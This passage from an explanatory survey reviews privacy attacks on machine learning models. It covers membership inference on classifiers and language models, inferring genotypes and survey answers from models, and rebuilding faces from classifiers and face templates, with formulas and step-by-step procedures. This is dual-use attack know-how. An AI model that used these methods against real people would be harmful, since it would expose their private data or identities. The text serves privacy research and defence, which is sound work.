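Jebreel, Sánchez and two co-authors argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) that such results overstate the danger. Researchers had often attacked models that were overconfident on their training data, and had chosen thresholds using the target model's own training records, which a real attacker lacks. Jebreel and his colleagues let the attacker train 256 shadow models on data from the same source, but the threshold had to be chosen from those models alone.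 Standard measures against overfitting weakened the attack considerably and made the classifiers more accurate. Starting from a model already trained on other data weakened the attack further. When members made up 10% of the candidates or fewer, precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower values. The records flagged at very low false-positive rates also changed a good deal between training runs, although the ranking of records by score was more stable.

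Josep Domingo-Ferrer, one of the co-authors, makes a more general objection in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025). An attacker who knows only someone's age, job and postcode may have found another person with the same details, so the target can plausibly deny being in the training data unless the data cover the whole population. This is a good objection to attacks that start from part of a record. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried such an attack in *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (2025), with white-box access and 40% of each record missing, and did only a little better than chance. The objection is weaker if the attacker has the complete photograph or document, as tracing normally assumes.

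### Language models

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in very large amounts of text. Its loss on a document is low if it gives each token a high probability, so the same attacks apply. They are harder to carry out because the model typically reads each document only once among billions of others, and training even one comparable reference model is expensive.

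In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier attacks had given weak results because they lacked reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on ordinary web text and attacked them with LiRA. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. When they trained on each document once, with the usual amount of text for the model's size, the AUC was always below 0.7, and it was 0.55 for the largest model. Repetition made tracing easier. Training a 140-million-weight model on the same text ten times raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80.

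Hayes and colleagues also trained 127 copies of one model on the same data, changing only the random seed that sets the document order. The attack's average success hardly varied between copies, but its results for individual documents did. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct identifications were of documents for which the results across the copies resembled coin tosses. Under a looser definition of instability, the figure was 42%. Correctly identifying one of these documents depends partly on luck in the training order.

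A newer experiment comes close to the baseline test, which compares a model with one trained without the record. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and their order. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, replacing a small part of the original text with the chosen documents. The reference was the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data in the same order except for those replacements.

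The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, which trained once on one document from each pair. In 85% of the pairs, training raised the probability of the inserted document more than that of its partner, so training on a document once does leave a trace. But with one threshold for all documents and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found only 3.8% of the members. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99% of the documents it flagged would be non-members. The attack also used a better reference model than a real attacker would have. Attacks without any reference model had an AUC of at most 0.57.

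Some documents were much easier to trace than others. With a separate threshold for each source, the attack found 52% of the inserted posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also made papers easier to trace. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found about 6% of papers that the model was trained on once, 41% of those it was trained on four times and 79% of those it was trained on eight times, although the figures for repeated papers are based on only about 100 pairs each. After the later training that turns the model into an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained.

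These experiments all used models with at most about a billion weights, so they don't establish how well tracing works on the much larger commercial models. They suggest that training a model once on an ordinary long document seldom leaves enough evidence to show that the document was used.

### Benchmarks that compared old text with new

Many papers had reported better results on language models, often because of how they chose the non-members. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted more than ten new attacks, most of them tested on collections assembled after the model was trained. A typical collection used articles from before the model's cutoff date as members and later articles as non-members. An article that mentions an event from February 2023 can't have been in data collected in 2022, so anyone can identify it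 as a non-member without consulting the model. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers with no access to the model beat the best published attacks on several such benchmarks.

The attacks did much worse when members and non-members came from the same source. Banaei and colleagues cite *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) among the studies that found most attacks close to chance in that setting. Newer benchmarks such as *CheckMIABench* (2026) use models whose training data are public, but they note that these benchmarks still lack a matching model trained without the documents.

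### Can tracing prove that a model was trained on someone's work?

Authors and publishers who sue AI companies need strong evidence that a model was trained on their work. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that tracing cannot provide it for commercial models. To make a fair accusation, plaintiffs have to show that the test result would have been unlikely if the model had not been trained on the document. Measuring that likelihood directly would require training more models without the document, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data and couldn't afford the computation.

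Testing the attack on other documents that the model has certainly not seen can't reliably establish the false-positive rate for a particular document. Zhang and colleagues imagine a document whose loss, under a model trained without it, would be 0 half the time and 1 the other half because of randomness in training. All other unseen documents have a loss of 1. Tests on those documents would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this document is 50%.

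Another suggestion is to compare a published work with unpublished drafts, which the model cannot have seen. But publishing a work also changes other text on the internet. Suppose J. K. Rowling had chosen at random between naming her hero Harry Potter and Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the text of the novel, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter.

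In the OLMo experiment, changing the random seed had little effect on the probability of documents that the model had never read, so chance variation in training mattered little. Similar texts were a major problem. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues had not inserted became more probable because the model had read other papers, and this effect was larger than that of inserting a paper. When they compared 13 papers that they had never inserted with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

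### Planted records and whole collections

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. If a model can reproduce a long passage word for word, chance is not a plausible explanation. Another kind relies on records planted in advance, called canaries. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each web page. Later it would rank the true number and the alternatives by the model's loss on each, from lowest to highest. If the model was not trained on the true number, that number is no more likely than any other to have a low loss. The chance that it is among the k lowest of N possible numbers is therefore at most k/N, however the developer trained the model. With a billion possible numbers, a place among the lowest ten million gives a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

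This guarantee holds only if the newspaper chose the number at random and the choice did not affect anything else in the training data. The method also cannot be applied to text that developers have already collected. Since a single exposure left only a faint trace in OLMo, a publisher would probably have to repeat the number or plant many. Watermarking instead spreads the random signal through the text. The writer's software slightly favours words from a secret, randomly chosen list, and a model trained on the text picks up some of this preference. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the preference is detectable even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

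Claimants can also test a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive, instead of a single document. Small differences add up across documents, as they do across thousands of SNPs. In the OLMo experiment, the average difference between an inserted document and its partner was about 0.7 standard deviations, too small to identify most documents. Over 13 pairs, the average is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, and a test with a 5% false positive rate detects training on the collection about 80% of the time.

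The 13-pair result required partners from the same source and a nearly ideal reference model. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the published version of OLMo from before the final stage of pretraining. Developers of closed commercial models usually publish neither the training data nor an earlier version of the model, so a claimant would have to find another reference model and show that the comparison documents are comparable.

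## How was a patient's genetic marker guessed from a drug-dosing model?

In attribute inference, an attacker uses a model to fill a gap in someone's record. The best-known case involves warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In 2014, researchers showed that someone who knew a patient's warfarin dose and a few ordinary facts, such as age and weight, could use a dosing formula to guess part of the patient's DNA.

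### The dosing formula

Warfarin is hard to prescribe because one patient may need ten times as much as another. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Some of the difference in dose is genetic. Warfarin interferes with the body's recycling of vitamin K, which blood needs to clot, and the gene VKORC1 takes part in that recycling. Variants of this gene explain about 27% of the variation in patients' stable doses, according to *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants*. A second gene, CYP2C9, affects how the body breaks the drug down.

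An international consortium collected patient records from nine countries and used them to fit a linear regression, a formula that calculates a dose by multiplying each of a patient's attributes by a fixed number and adding up the results. The attributes include both genes, age, height, weight, race and other medicines. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) fitted such a formula to 2,644 of the patients and kept 853 others aside for comparison. These records are public, but researchers with similar data often publish only the formula, and Fredrikson and colleagues wanted to know what someone could learn about patients from the formula alone.

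The attacker tries to find out which of three VKORC1 genotypes a patient has. The attacker can run the formula on any input and knows the patient's stable dose, perhaps from a prescription, and some or all of the patient's non-genetic attributes. The attacker also knows how common each value of each attribute is and how large the formula's errors usually are, both of which medical papers often publish.

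### Trying every genotype

The formula goes from genotype to dose. The attacker wants to go from dose to genotype, and Fredrikson and colleagues named this model inversion. The attacker completes the patient's record with each possible genotype in turn, runs the formula and compares the predicted dose with the real one. A genotype scores well if it is common and if its predicted dose is close to the real dose. When the genotype is the only unknown, the score of genotype v is

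score(v) = p(v) × exp(−(y − f(v))² / (2σ²))

where p(v) is the share of people with that genotype, y is the real dose, f(v) is the predicted dose and σ is the standard deviation of the formula's errors. The attacker picks the genotype with the highest score.

Here is an invented example with only two genotypes. The patient really takes 29 milligrams a week, and σ is 5.

| Genotype | Share of people | Predicted dose | Error | Exponential term | Score |
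|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 35 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Second | 0.4 | 28 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The attacker picks the second genotype, although the first is more common. Dividing the scores by their sum gives the second genotype a probability of about 57%. If the formula were less accurate, with a σ of 10, the scores would be about 0.50 and 0.40, and the attacker would pick the first. A more accurate dosing formula therefore reveals more about the patient's genes.

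If other attributes are missing too, the attacker adds up the scores of all the records that have genotype v and agree with the known facts:

score(v) = Σ π(y, f(x′)) × p₁(x′₁) × p₂(x′₂) × … × p_d(x′_d)

Each x′ is one completed record, π(y, f(x′)) is the probability that the real dose is y when the formula predicts f(x′), and each p_i is the share of people with that value of attribute i. Multiplying these shares assumes the attributes are independent. If they are, no other rule makes fewer mistakes on average with the same information. Jayaraman and Evans call independence a very strong assumption. Because real attributes are often correlated, they recommend replacing p(v) with the share of *similar* people who have the genotype.

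The attack identified the VKORC1 genotype correctly in up to 58% of cases, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. A regression that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the genotype was only about 5 percentage points better. For the gene CYP2C9, neither the attack nor a regression trained to predict that genotype did better than always guessing the most common one, which was right 75% of the time.

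### How much depends on the patient's own record?

Critics of such results argue that this is ordinary statistical inference, since a warfarin dose is a clue to any patient's VKORC1 genotype. Jayaraman and Evans cite Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as arguing that such inferences are simply science. Other experts took the same position in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a response written during a 2021 dispute over the US census.

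Comparing 58% with 36% can't resolve this objection, because the difference reflects everything the attacker learned from the formula, including biology. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) criticises before-and-after comparisons for counting even general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, as a privacy violation.

The baseline test measures how much difference the patient's own record made to the attack. Fredrikson and colleagues came close to running this test when they attacked the 853 patients whose records they had kept out of the training data. The attack on VKORC1 was about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for these patients. Across 100 different splits of the data, the average difference was too large to be explained by chance. Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017) later defined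 a general measure of attribute inference as the attack's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on other records.

The warfarin attack therefore passes the baseline test, but only for about 3 of its 22 points. It also gained the other 19 against patients whose data was not used to build the formula.

### Decision trees that show their counts

A person's own record mattered much more in a follow-up paper, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015). The paper is better known for its attack on face classifiers, but it also describes an attack on decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to a record, and each branch ends in a prediction.

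Fredrikson and colleagues attacked two decision trees that people had published on BigML, an online machine-learning service. One predicted how people like their steak cooked, and the attack covered 332 respondents to the survey behind it, who had also said whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other used data from the General Social Survey, a large American survey, to predict how happy people were in their marriages. That attack covered 16,127 respondents who had said whether they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. In both cases, the attacker knew a respondent's other answers and tried to infer the one about cheating or pornography.

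The 2014 rule worked badly on the marriage survey. It seldom identified anyone as having watched pornography, and about 60% of the people it did identify had said no. It found about 30 of the roughly 3,000 people who had said yes, and wrongly identified nearly 50 others.

For trees that their owners had made fully public, BigML also showed how many training records had followed each branch. The new attack uses these counts, so it needs white-box access. The attacker looks for the branches that fit the target's known answers and gives more weight to those that more records followed. Suppose the known answers fit two branches, one for people who have cheated and one for people who haven't. If 40 records followed the first and two followed the second, "yes" is the better guess.

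| | Steak survey: "yes" guesses that were right | Steak survey: "yes" answers found | Marriage survey: "yes" guesses that were right | Marriage survey: "yes" answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 rule | 85.7% | 21.1% | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Branch counts | 100% | 21.1% | 100% | 0.7% |

With the counts, the attack made no false positives, but it found only 12 of the 57 people in the steak survey who had admitted cheating, and about 20 of the 3,000 in the marriage survey. The paper's overall accuracy figures for the marriage survey can't all be right. It reports 80.3% for this attack and 82.0% for always guessing "no", but an attack with no false positives must be at least as accurate as always guessing "no".

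To test whether being in the training data mattered, Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data and attacked both halves. They reported that the attacks did worse on people whose answers the tree had not used, with gaps of up to 70% in precision and up to 20% in the share of "yes" answers found. This is probably because some branches held so few people that their counts almost described individuals.

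This attack clearly passes the baseline test. But its precision is perfect only for people in the training data, so an attacker first has to know that the target took the survey.

### Later attacks and the simpler explanation

In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that don't require knowing how common each value of the sensitive attribute is. They expected a model to be more accurate and more confident when given a training record with the true value filled in. Their attacker tries every value and checks each prediction against the known correct answer. If only one value leads to a correct prediction, the attacker picks it. If several do, the attacker picks the one that gives the highest confidence. If every prediction is wrong, the attacker picks the value that gives the lowest confidence.

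Mehnaz and colleagues tried this on the steak survey, with age as the hidden attribute. The attack picked the correct age group out of four for 47% of respondents, compared with 28% for always guessing the most common group. For 75 of the 331 respondents, only one age group led to a correct prediction of how they liked their steak, and a variant of the attack was right for 96% of these respondents. That could well be memorisation, but the survey was too small for the researchers to set some respondents aside, so it is unknown whether the result passes the baseline test.

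Researchers could run the comparison on a larger set of census records. The model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the hidden attribute was marital status. The attacks worked as well on people outside the training data as on people in it, so the result fails the baseline test.

Their detailed figures suggest why. One attack uses only the model's predictions, without the confidences, and assumes the attacker knows each person's income group. Against a decision tree, its guesses matched the rule "married if they earn more than $50,000, otherwise single" for 99.6% of the 35,222 people in the training data. Anyone who knows that high earners are more often married could apply this rule without a model.

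Mehnaz and colleagues compared their attacks with random guessing and with always guessing the most common value, but not with imputation. Jayaraman and Evans later compared the confidence-based attack with imputation and found that imputation was more accurate in three of four settings.

Mehnaz and colleagues also found that some groups were more exposed than others. Against a neural network trained on the census records, the attack that doesn't use confidence scores guessed marital status correctly for 85.9% of women but only 62.4% of men. Among racial groups, it was most accurate for Black people, at 78.2%. An average over everyone can hide a serious risk to one group. But these gaps don't show that the network memorised more about women, because if the attack mostly infers marital status from income, it will do better in any group where the two are more closely related. The researchers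 considered whether the network's own accuracy explained the gaps. It was higher for women, but it did not account for the differences between racial groups.

### When the attacker doesn't know the population

Jayaraman and Evans reply to McSherry that inferring facts about a population is harmless only if the attacker could have learned them elsewhere. Warfarin is fairly harmless by that standard, because dozens of papers had already described how the two genes affect the dose. But a company's customers or a hospital's patients may differ from the general public in ways that no one has published.

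In their white-box attack, the attacker gets the missing knowledge from the network itself. The attacker runs a few records with known ethnicity through the network and notes which neurons, the network's internal units, are more active for Hispanic patients. The attacker then ranks other patients by the activity of the ten neurons that best indicate Hispanic ethnicity.

In a similar test on census data, the attacker had 500 records to learn from and had to pick the 100 people most likely to be Asian. The neuron attack got 82 right and imputation got 25. With 50 records, the neuron attack got 67 right and imputation got 55. This suggests that imputation worked unusually badly with 500 records, so the first comparison somewhat overstates the neuron attack's advantage.

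Jayaraman and Evans then tested whether the patients' own records had exposed them. In the Texas hospital data, they found an average of 39 Hispanic patients whom the neuron attack confidently identified as Hispanic but imputation had classed as non-Hispanic. They deleted these patients from the training data and retrained the network. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed, 11 others had become exposed, and the attack's overall success had hardly changed. The neuron attack therefore fails the baseline test, even though it gives the attacker information that imputation doesn't.

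The source of the leak determines who can prevent it, although, as Jayaraman and Evans point out, it makes no difference to someone the inference harms. People who declined the steak survey would have been much safer from the attack on its branch counts. Keeping a patient's record out of the training data for the hospital's neural network barely protects that patient from the neuron attack. Only the hospital can reduce that risk, by restricting access to the network or limiting what it discloses.

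## How is a face rebuilt from a face classifier?

The warfarin attack tries every possible value of the missing attribute. An attacker can do that with three genotypes but not with a photograph, which has thousands of pixels. The attacker has to search for the right image instead, using the classifier's confidence as a guide.

### Starting from a blank image

Fredrikson and colleagues tried this in the 2015 paper that also describes the attack on the steak and marriage surveys. Their attacker has a face classifier and knows the name of someone in its training data. The attack looks for the image x with the lowest cost

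c(x) = 1 − f_name(x)

where f_name(x) is the classifier's confidence that x shows the named person. It begins with an image in which every pixel is zero. Each step works like a step of training, except that it changes the pixels instead of the weights:

new x = Process(x − λ∇c(x))

Here ∇c(x) is the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels, λ is the step size, and Process is an optional clean-up that removes noise and sharpens the image. The search ends after 5,000 steps, or sooner if the cost stops improving or falls below a set level.

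The targets were three neural networks trained to recognise 40 people in a public collection of 400 black-and-white photographs. Seven photographs of each person were used for training and three for testing.

| Network | Hidden layers | Errors on test photographs | Time to rebuild a face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | None | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds |
| Multilayer perceptron | One | 4.2% | 22 minutes |
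| Stacked denoising autoencoder | Two | 3.3% | 12 minutes |

Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether people could recognise the rebuilt faces. Each worker saw a rebuilt face next to five real photographs and had to pick the matching person or answer that nobody matched. The photographs included the target 80% of the time.

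The softmax network gave the most recognisable faces. According to the paper's introduction, workers were right more than 80% of the time on average for this network, and skilled workers close to 95% of the time. In the detailed results, accuracy is 75% across all line-ups and up to 87% for those that included the target. "Skilled" workers were those who had done at least five tasks and got at least 75% right, so the 95% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the group. The other two networks gave blurrier faces, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance. The test was fairly easy, because the wrong answers were randomly chosen people, and glasses or a beard could be enough to rule most of them out.

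### Using only the confidence scores

An attacker with black-box access can't compute the gradient but can estimate it by changing each pixel slightly in turn and noting how the confidence changes. With 10,304 pixels and two queries for each, one step takes about 20,600 queries. Against the softmax network, the attack took about a minute and produced faces that looked identical to those from the white-box attack. For the other two networks, Fredrikson and colleagues calculated that a single face would take 50 to 80 days.

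They also tested rounding the confidences as a simple defence against the black-box attack on the softmax network. With rounding to the nearest 0.05, the attack no longer produced a recognisable face, and with rounding to the nearest 0.1 it produced no image at all. This is probably because a small change to one pixel barely affects the confidence. With 40 people, the average confidence in any one of them is 0.025, which rounds to 0. If the confidence for the blank image is about that low, it will still round to 0 after any small change, and the attacker will measure no gradient. Rounding does not protect against an attacker who has the weights, and the researchers did not test attacks designed to get around it.

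### Why the search fails on deep networks

In *The Secret Revealer* (2020), Zhang, Jia and colleagues ran the 2015 attack on three much deeper networks trained to recognise 1,000 celebrities. Attack accuracy, the share of rebuilt images that a separate classifier assigns to the right person, was about 0%. This measure is a stand-in for human judgement and can be misleading.

The search had found images that the target networks classified as the intended people, but the images were meaningless patterns. Training teaches a network to tell real photographs of faces apart, and places almost no constraint on its output for the far more numerous pixel combinations that aren't faces. Many of these get a high confidence for patient 212 by accident, and a search that can change every pixel freely is far more likely to end at one of them than at a face. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples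 when someone uses them to fool a classifier.

### Searching only among faces

Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with a generative prior, an image generator that restricts the search to realistic faces. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained together. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs, while the generator learns to make images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training on public photographs of faces, the generator turns almost any latent vector into something that looks like a face. The photographs need no labels and don't have to include the attacker's targets.

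The attacker then adjusts the latent vector z instead of the pixels. *Confidently Wrong* writes the loss that most later attacks minimise in a form equivalent to

L(z) = L_identity(T(G(z)), c) + γ L_prior(z)

G(z) is the face that the generator makes from z, and T(G(z)) is the target model's output for that face. The identity term is low when the target model is confident that the face belongs to class c, such as patient 212 at the clinic. The prior term is low when the face looks realistic, and γ sets how much realism counts. Zhang and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the confidence as the identity term and the negative of the discriminator's score as the prior term. They gave the identity term 100 times the weight of the prior term, which corresponds to a γ of 0.01. They ran the search for 1,500 steps from each of five random starting points and kept the face with the lowest identity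 term.

Attack accuracy rose from about 0% to 28%, 44% and 46% on the three networks. A generator can make convincing faces without using any information from the target model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested one on its own, and it scored 0%. In a harder comparison, the attacker had a photograph with the middle of the face blocked out. Filling the gap with the generator alone led to a correct identification 34% of the time. Using the target model as well raised this to between 78% and 82%, an increase due to information from the model.

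The most accurate target networks were also the most vulnerable, as with the warfarin formula, where smaller errors made the genotype easier to guess. In 2015 the opposite had seemed true, because the least accurate of the three networks gave the clearest faces. The deeper networks were probably no safer, but the pixel search was too weak to extract the information from them.

Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, strengthened the attack in two ways. They had the target model label the public photographs and trained the GAN on those labels too, so that the generator learned the features the target model uses to tell people apart. They also searched for a range of latent vectors for each person instead of a single vector, describing the range by a mean and a spread. Sampling from this range gives faces of one person with different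 poses, expressions and hair. However, the attacker has to train a new generator for every target model.

### The Plug & Play attack

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, showed that an attacker can download a generator and use it unchanged against many models. They used a StyleGAN2 generator that others had trained on high-resolution portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The attack has three stages.

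First, the attacker generates 2,000 random faces, scores each one and its mirror image with the target model, and keeps the 200 with the highest confidence for the target person. This takes little compute and avoids starting from a face that looks nothing like the target.

Second, the attacker adjusts the 200 latent vectors by gradient descent. At every step the program crops the faces at random before passing them to the target model, so that a face has to score well in many slightly different versions. Struppek and colleagues also replaced the usual loss. With minus the logarithm of the confidence, the gradient with respect to the target person's raw score is the confidence minus 1. Its size is 0.1 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99. The search therefore nearly stops once the model is confident, even if the face still has the wrong nose. Their loss is a distance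 from hyperbolic geometry, called the Poincaré distance:

L = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the list of raw scores, divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v is a list with 0.9999 for the target person and 0 for everyone else. In this geometry, distances grow very quickly near the edge of a ball of radius 1. Since v lies almost on the edge, the distance from u to v is still large when the confidence is already high, and the gradient stays useful for longer.

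Third, the attacker has to decide which of the 200 results to trust. The target model's confidence is now close to 1 for nearly all of them, including some that look nothing like the target. Struppek and colleagues show three quite different faces, all wrong, that the model assigned to the same person with a confidence near 1. To filter out such faces, the attacker makes 100 randomly cropped and stretched versions of each result, averages the model's confidence over them, and keeps the 50 results with the highest averages. For the three wrong faces, the average fell to nearly 0. A face that has the target's features tends to keep a high confidence because those features survive the cropping.

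The researchers tested what each part contributed by changing one at a time in attacks on a network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 actors.

| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 94.0% |
| No random cropping during the search | 92.5% |
| No selection of starting faces | 90.3% |
| No final selection | 80.5% |
| With a discriminator added to the loss | 79.4% |
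| With the usual loss instead of the Poincaré distance | 76.0% |

The complete attack has no separate prior term, so γ is zero and only the generator keeps the images realistic. Struppek and colleagues left out a discriminator because it would pull the faces towards the style of the public photographs and away from that of the private photographs. Adding one made the results worse.

Against another network trained on the same actors, Plug & Play had an attack accuracy of 88%, compared with 13% for the attack by Zhang and colleagues and 6% for the one by Chen and colleagues. The older attacks were at a disadvantage because they were designed for small images and for public photographs similar to the private ones. But an attacker is unlikely to have such similar photographs, so the new conditions were also more realistic. Generating 200 faces took about five minutes on one graphics processor.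 With a generator trained on faces from works of art, accuracy was still 73% to 80% on FaceScrub, but only 31% to 40% on a larger collection of celebrities.

Researchers still use Plug & Play as a standard attack in 2026. Later methods mostly give the search more freedom. IF-GMI, which *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) tests alongside Plug & Play, adjusts the generator's intermediate features as well as the latent vector, so it can reach faces that no latent vector alone would produce. PPDG, one of the attacks in *Confidently Wrong*, runs an attack and then retrains the generator on the resulting faces, which brings the generator's output closer to the private data.

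### Attacks that use only scores or labels

All these attacks need the weights to compute gradients. With black-box access, the generator still helps a great deal, because the attacker searches over a few hundred latent numbers instead of thousands of pixels. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two leading black-box attacks still needed 80,000 and 120,000 queries to rebuild the first face. Commercial face recognition services charge about a tenth of a cent or more per query, so that face would cost roughly $100, and the provider could easily notice so many similar requests.

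Li and colleagues reduced this to 3,500 queries. Their attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the target model and uses the confidences it returns to train a local stand-in, starting from a face recognition model available online. Because the attacker has the stand-in's weights, they can run a white-box attack on it without querying the target. They then use the resulting face as the starting point for a search on the target, which takes another 1,000 queries and needs no gradients. The attacker can reuse the stand-in for other people, so reconstructing 50 faces takes 52,500 queries.

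Training the stand-in is the hard part because random faces cover the private identities very unevenly. When Li and colleagues sent 20,000 generated faces to a model that knew 8,631 people, about 66% of those people were never the model's top choice. To compensate, they trained three classifiers together and gave more weight to people who rarely appeared among the top ten choices. In one test, the attack succeeded 69% or 74% of the time, depending on the stand-in. An earlier method that used 80,000 queries reached 63%, and Plug & Play, which had access to the model's weights, reached 98%.

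Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, showed that the patient number alone may be enough. They reasoned that the most typical face for a patient is well inside the region of faces that the model assigns to that patient, far from the boundary with other patients. The attacker can find such a point without seeing any confidences:

1. Generate random faces until the model labels one as patient 212.
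2. Choose 32 random points at a fixed distance from its latent vector, and query the label of the face at each point.
3. If some of the faces get another label, average the directions in which they lie and move the latent vector the opposite way.
4. If all 32 are labelled 212, increase the distance by 30%.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no larger sphere fits inside the region.

On a network that recognised 1,000 celebrities, the attack reached 76% accuracy, compared with 82% for the white-box attack by Chen and colleagues and 32% for the one by Zhang and colleagues. It needed 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. The results also support the reasoning behind the attack, since accuracy rose from 23% for points where only the smallest sphere fitted to 80% for points where the sphere was about six times as wide. Accuracy fell again for the few people for whom the search found even larger spheres.

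These results weaken the case for rounding the confidences. Rounding can make an attack harder, but it can't rule one out if an attacker can rebuild faces from labels alone. The label-only attack is limited in practice by its first step, which needs a random face that the model already assigns to the target. The uneven coverage that Li and colleagues found suggests that, in a model with thousands of identities, finding such a face could take a very large number of queries for most people.

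In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the attacker adds random noise to pictures from the target's class, counts how often the classifier's label changes, and uses that rate to estimate its hidden confidence. A second network then turns the estimated confidences into a face. But the attacker must already have pictures of the target, such as photographs in profile, so the attack reveals much less new information.

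### Faces from stolen templates

A clinic that uses a face classifier to log patients in would have to retrain it every time a patient joined. Most modern face recognition systems avoid this by using an encoder, a network that turns any photograph of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding or template. The system stores one template for each user. When someone looks into the camera, the system computes a new template and accepts the person if it is similar enough to the stored one.

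*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes template inversion from classifier inversion. An attacker who inverts a classifier starts from a name and looks for a face that the model learned in training, whereas template inversion starts from an encoding of one particular photograph, usually of someone who was not in the encoder's training data. The information about the face comes from the stolen template, and the encoder only helps the attacker to read it. Template inversion is therefore closer to cracking a stolen password file than to extracting training data from a model. Attackers can get templates from leaked databases, dishonest insiders or intercepted transmissions (*LBFTI*, 2026).

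Early attacks trained a network to turn templates directly into images, but the faces were blurry. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) describes how later attacks converted the template into a latent vector for StyleGAN, which produced much sharper images. *GMoE-FTI* (2026) aims to handle templates from many kinds of encoder with a single network, trained using only the encoders' outputs when queried.

Wang and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. Their attacker prepares 1,000 noise patterns that produce good faces, picks the three whose face templates are most similar to the stolen one, and adjusts the noise to increase the similarity. The search stops at a similarity of 0.98 or 0.99, because going further tends to exploit quirks of that one encoder. They used four face recognition models to compare the rebuilt faces with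 other photographs of the same people. Depending on the dataset and the encoder under attack, 74.5% to 94.7% of these comparisons were matches. Ten volunteers judged that the rebuilt face and the original showed the same person in 71.5% of cases. The attack recovers what the person looks like but not the original photograph, so it wouldn't reproduce background details such as the wall clock behind patient 212.

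An attacker may not need the template. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes an attack on services that return only a similarity score between an uploaded picture and a chosen user. The attacker repeatedly changes the picture, using the scores to guide the changes.

How much a template reveals depends on what its encoder was trained to do. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of inversion attack on several encoders. For ArcFace and AdaFace, which were built for face recognition, a face recognition model matched 67% to 100% of the rebuilt faces to the person in the original photograph. For four general-purpose encoders, including CLIP, which links pictures to text, the rates ranged from about zero to a few per cent. Unlike these encoders, a face encoder is trained to keep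 the features that identify a person and ignore everything else.

The rates for ArcFace and AdaFace probably overstate how often a rebuilt face would get past a real login. George and colleagues set the match threshold where the model wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. Real systems are usually stricter and aim to accept only one stranger in 10,000 to one in a million. The other encoders may also be vulnerable despite their low rates, since the researchers point out that a better generator or a longer search might succeed where these attacks failed.

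## Does the rebuilt face show the real person?

In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues paid people to match rebuilt faces with photographs. Nearly all later researchers have used a second neural network instead of people. Two recent studies found serious faults in how researchers measure success, but one concluded that published figures overstate what models leak and the other that they understate it.

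### How researchers score a rebuilt face

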